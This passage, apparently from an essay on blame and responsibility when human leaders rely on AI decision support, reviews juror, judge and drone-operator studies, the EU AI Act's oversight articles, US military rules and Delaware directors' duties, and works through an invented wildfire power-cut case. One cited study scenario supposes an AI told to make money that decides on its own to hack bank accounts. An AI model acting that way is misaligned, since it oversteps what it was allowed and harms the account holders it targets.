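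The same team later varied what the radiologist did after the AI flagged the scan. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of jurors found fault when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, and 53 per cent did when the radiologist reviewed it twice. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports 282 participants. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 points. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second review made jurors less likely to blame the doctor but did not help the patient. Jurors may be right to credit the extra care, but a hospital could adopt a second review for legal protection without checking whether it catches anything.

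The pattern seems to be different for judges. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), asked Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In the first study, which combined two samples, people blamed the judge about 9 per cent more for following an algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 per cent more for overriding one. Both effects were small, and neither was significant in a second study of 1,423 people. Advice from a probation officer made about as much difference as advice from an algorithm.

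On average, following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, nor did ignoring it bring more. But when the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. There was also some evidence that people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. A leader therefore cannot count on avoiding criticism by either following a machine's advice or overriding it.

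The two sets of results may differ because the brain bleed could be found on the scan, whereas nobody could know what the driver would do. Observers might forgive a leader more readily for rejecting a forecast than for rejecting a correct reading of an image. The participants also answered different questions, since jurors gave a verdict and the others rated blame on a scale.

Advice may shift responsibility without reducing punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants saw people who followed selfish advice as slightly less responsible when it came from a human than when it came from an AI. The gap was about two points (37.8 against 35.7 on a scale where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser), and participants did not punish the followers of human advice any less. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality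 to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack bank accounts. People blamed the hacker more, whether that was the human or the AI. A leader who chooses how to carry out a machine's general recommendation is likely to be blamed in the same way.

How responsible the decision-maker feels is a separate question. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Don't blame me* with 274 people overseeing a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action. The screen listed six actions, but for most participants an AI had disabled some, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, every choice led to a crash.

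People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and caused less of the outcome. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action could have refused it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions (3 per cent). They made better decisions than the other groups because the AI left them with the right action in the first nine emergencies.

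A designer could exploit this by adding a useless second button, which might make operators feel responsible without giving them more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their experiment imposed a severe time limit but did not induce acute stress. The studies of jurors and judges measured the opinions of people reading calmly about someone else's decision, who may overestimate how much a stressed leader could take in.

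### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the current rules on human oversight. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations
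- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

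Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision. A supplier could provide clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a large "reject" button, and the customer could still allow only six seconds per case. A regulator might answer that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in six seconds, and that the required support includes enough staff. That is probably the better reading, but it leaves the most important condition, time, open to interpretation. Awareness of automation bias is also limited protection, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice.

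The Act's high-risk category includes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients, so the Act will matter to ambulance services and hospitals. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover a targeting system, even though wrong advice from one can kill more people than wrong advice from most of the software the Act covers.

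The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Military rules and directors' duties

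The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not planning software in general. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, as long as the operator decides whether to select each one. The definition requires only that the operator make the selection, however much the machine has influenced it, so it permits an officer to approve every item on a ranked list.

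The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, defines military AI to include systems that help defence leaders decide. It calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias and for a responsible human chain of command. But it is not legally binding, and support for newer commitments has been weak. Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed the summit's declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

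UN talks in Geneva have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group of government experts at these talks had a mandate to work out elements of an agreement in time for a treaty review conference in November 2026. Its drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most decision support does not meet the definition of such a weapon, because a person formally approves each recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence on who dies.

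Company directors have an older and more general duty to inform themselves before they decide. The leading American case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), from Delaware. The directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. They had the authority to approve or refuse the sale, and the price was well above the market price, but the court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves adequately.

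Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The statute refers to a "person", and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as one. An executive who relies on AI advice for legal protection may therefore get less of it than a consultant's report would provide. However, Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a careless director may pay nothing.

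| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | Is it binding? | Does it set a minimum time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk civilian uses | Yes, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mainly where it is part of a weapon system | Yes, within the US Defense Department | No |
| Political Declaration | Yes | No | No |
| UN drafts on autonomous weapons | Mostly not | No | No |
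| Directors' duty in Delaware | Yes, as part of any board decision | Yes, with limited liability | No |

### Five questions that separate support from displacement

A system supports a leader who could still have decided differently for good reasons, and displaces one who would have approved its advice almost regardless of the facts. Five questions help distinguish these cases, and each "no" helps identify who could have made the answer "yes".

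| Question | Why it matters | Who can usually change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the leader have authority to refuse? | Without it, the approval is a formality | Senior managers or commanders |
| Was there time to judge this case? | A right to refuse is useless if nobody can find a reason | Whoever sets the deadline, workload and staffing |
| Was the relevant information available? | Nobody can answer for a fact they could not have known | Designers and suppliers of data |
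| Was the leader competent to judge the advice? | The leader must know the subject and how the system fails | Whoever chooses and trains the leader |
| Was there a real alternative? | A refusal must lead to something workable | Planners, and those who control resources |

The first, third and fifth questions restate Matthias's conditions of a free choice, knowledge and alternatives. The question about competence comes from Article 26 and from tracing's requirement that someone understand the system. None of the rules above directly covers time, but Amoroso and his co-authors show why it belongs on the list.

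Strong answers to four questions cannot make up for a clear "no" on the fifth. A skilled officer with full authority and perfect data still cannot judge a case without time to consider it. But the answers are often matters of degree, and a "no" does not automatically excuse the leader. Someone who knows they cannot check the advice can say so, ask for help or refuse to sign. They share the blame if they could safely have done this but stayed silent.

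### Fifty recommendations in an hour

In an invented example, an electricity company learns at 17:00 that a dry windstorm will arrive at 18:00. Fallen power lines could start wildfires, so the company's software recommends cutting power to 50 sections of the network. The duty manager must approve or reject each cut before the wind arrives. If a line stays on, it could start a fire that burns a village, but cutting its power could kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

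With 50 recommendations an hour, the manager has 72 seconds for each. Calls with the fire service take 15 minutes of that hour, which leaves 54 seconds for each recommendation. Opening a recommendation and recording an answer takes 14 seconds, so 40 seconds remain for judgment.

A proper check means comparing the forecast with the nearest wind gauge, looking up vulnerable customers and calling the local crew. That takes four minutes. Including the 14 seconds of clicking for each, 50 checks would take about three and a half hours. The manager could complete ten in the 45 minutes available.

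| Question | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager may reject any cut | Each rejection needs a written reason, while an approval needs one tap |
| Time | One hour | 40 seconds per cut, for a check that takes 240 |
| Information | A map and a fire-risk score | The list of customers with medical equipment is in another system |
| Competence | 15 years in the control room | No training in how the software goes wrong |
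| Alternative | Leave the line on and send a crew to watch it | Three crews for 50 sections |

The manager approves all 50 cuts. Section 31 includes the home of a man whose ventilator battery runs out during the night. The manager's name is in the log, but for most of the list the software had replaced the manager's judgment. The executives who gave one person an hour for this work should answer for that, along with whoever left the medical list out of the display. Putting all the blame on the manager would make them a moral crumple zone, but they are partly responsible if they knew they could check only ten cuts and could have told someone by 17:05.

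Approving the whole list does not by itself prove that the software displaced the manager's judgment, because every recommendation might have been right. An average of 40 seconds per case is not conclusive either. The manager could approve 45 easy cases in 20 seconds each and spend six minutes on each of the other five. That might be excellent judgment, but only if the manager had a sound way of finding those five. If the software chose them, its selection would also determine which of its mistakes a person might catch.

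The company could have kept a person in control by splitting the list among five qualified people, who could have completed all 50 checks with 45 minutes of work each. Or it could have agreed on a rule in calm weather, such as letting the software cut power without individual review wherever two independent gauges exceed a limit and nobody on the section depends on medical equipment. If 40 sections met the rule and confirming this took two minutes, the manager would have 43 minutes for the other ten, or 258 seconds each. That is just enough for a full check and the clicking, though acute stress could easily use up the margin.

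Without the software, the manager would have faced the same storm with less information, and the 50 quick approvals may well have prevented more deaths than they caused. But nobody had time to understand the 50 precise decisions the software recommended. Without it, the manager might have made one broad decision, such as cutting power to the whole ridge, and could have explained it.

If fast automatic cuts save lives, the company should use them and call them automatic. The executive who approved the rule would then answer for the 40 cuts made under it, and the duty manager would answer for the ten that the manager had time to judge.
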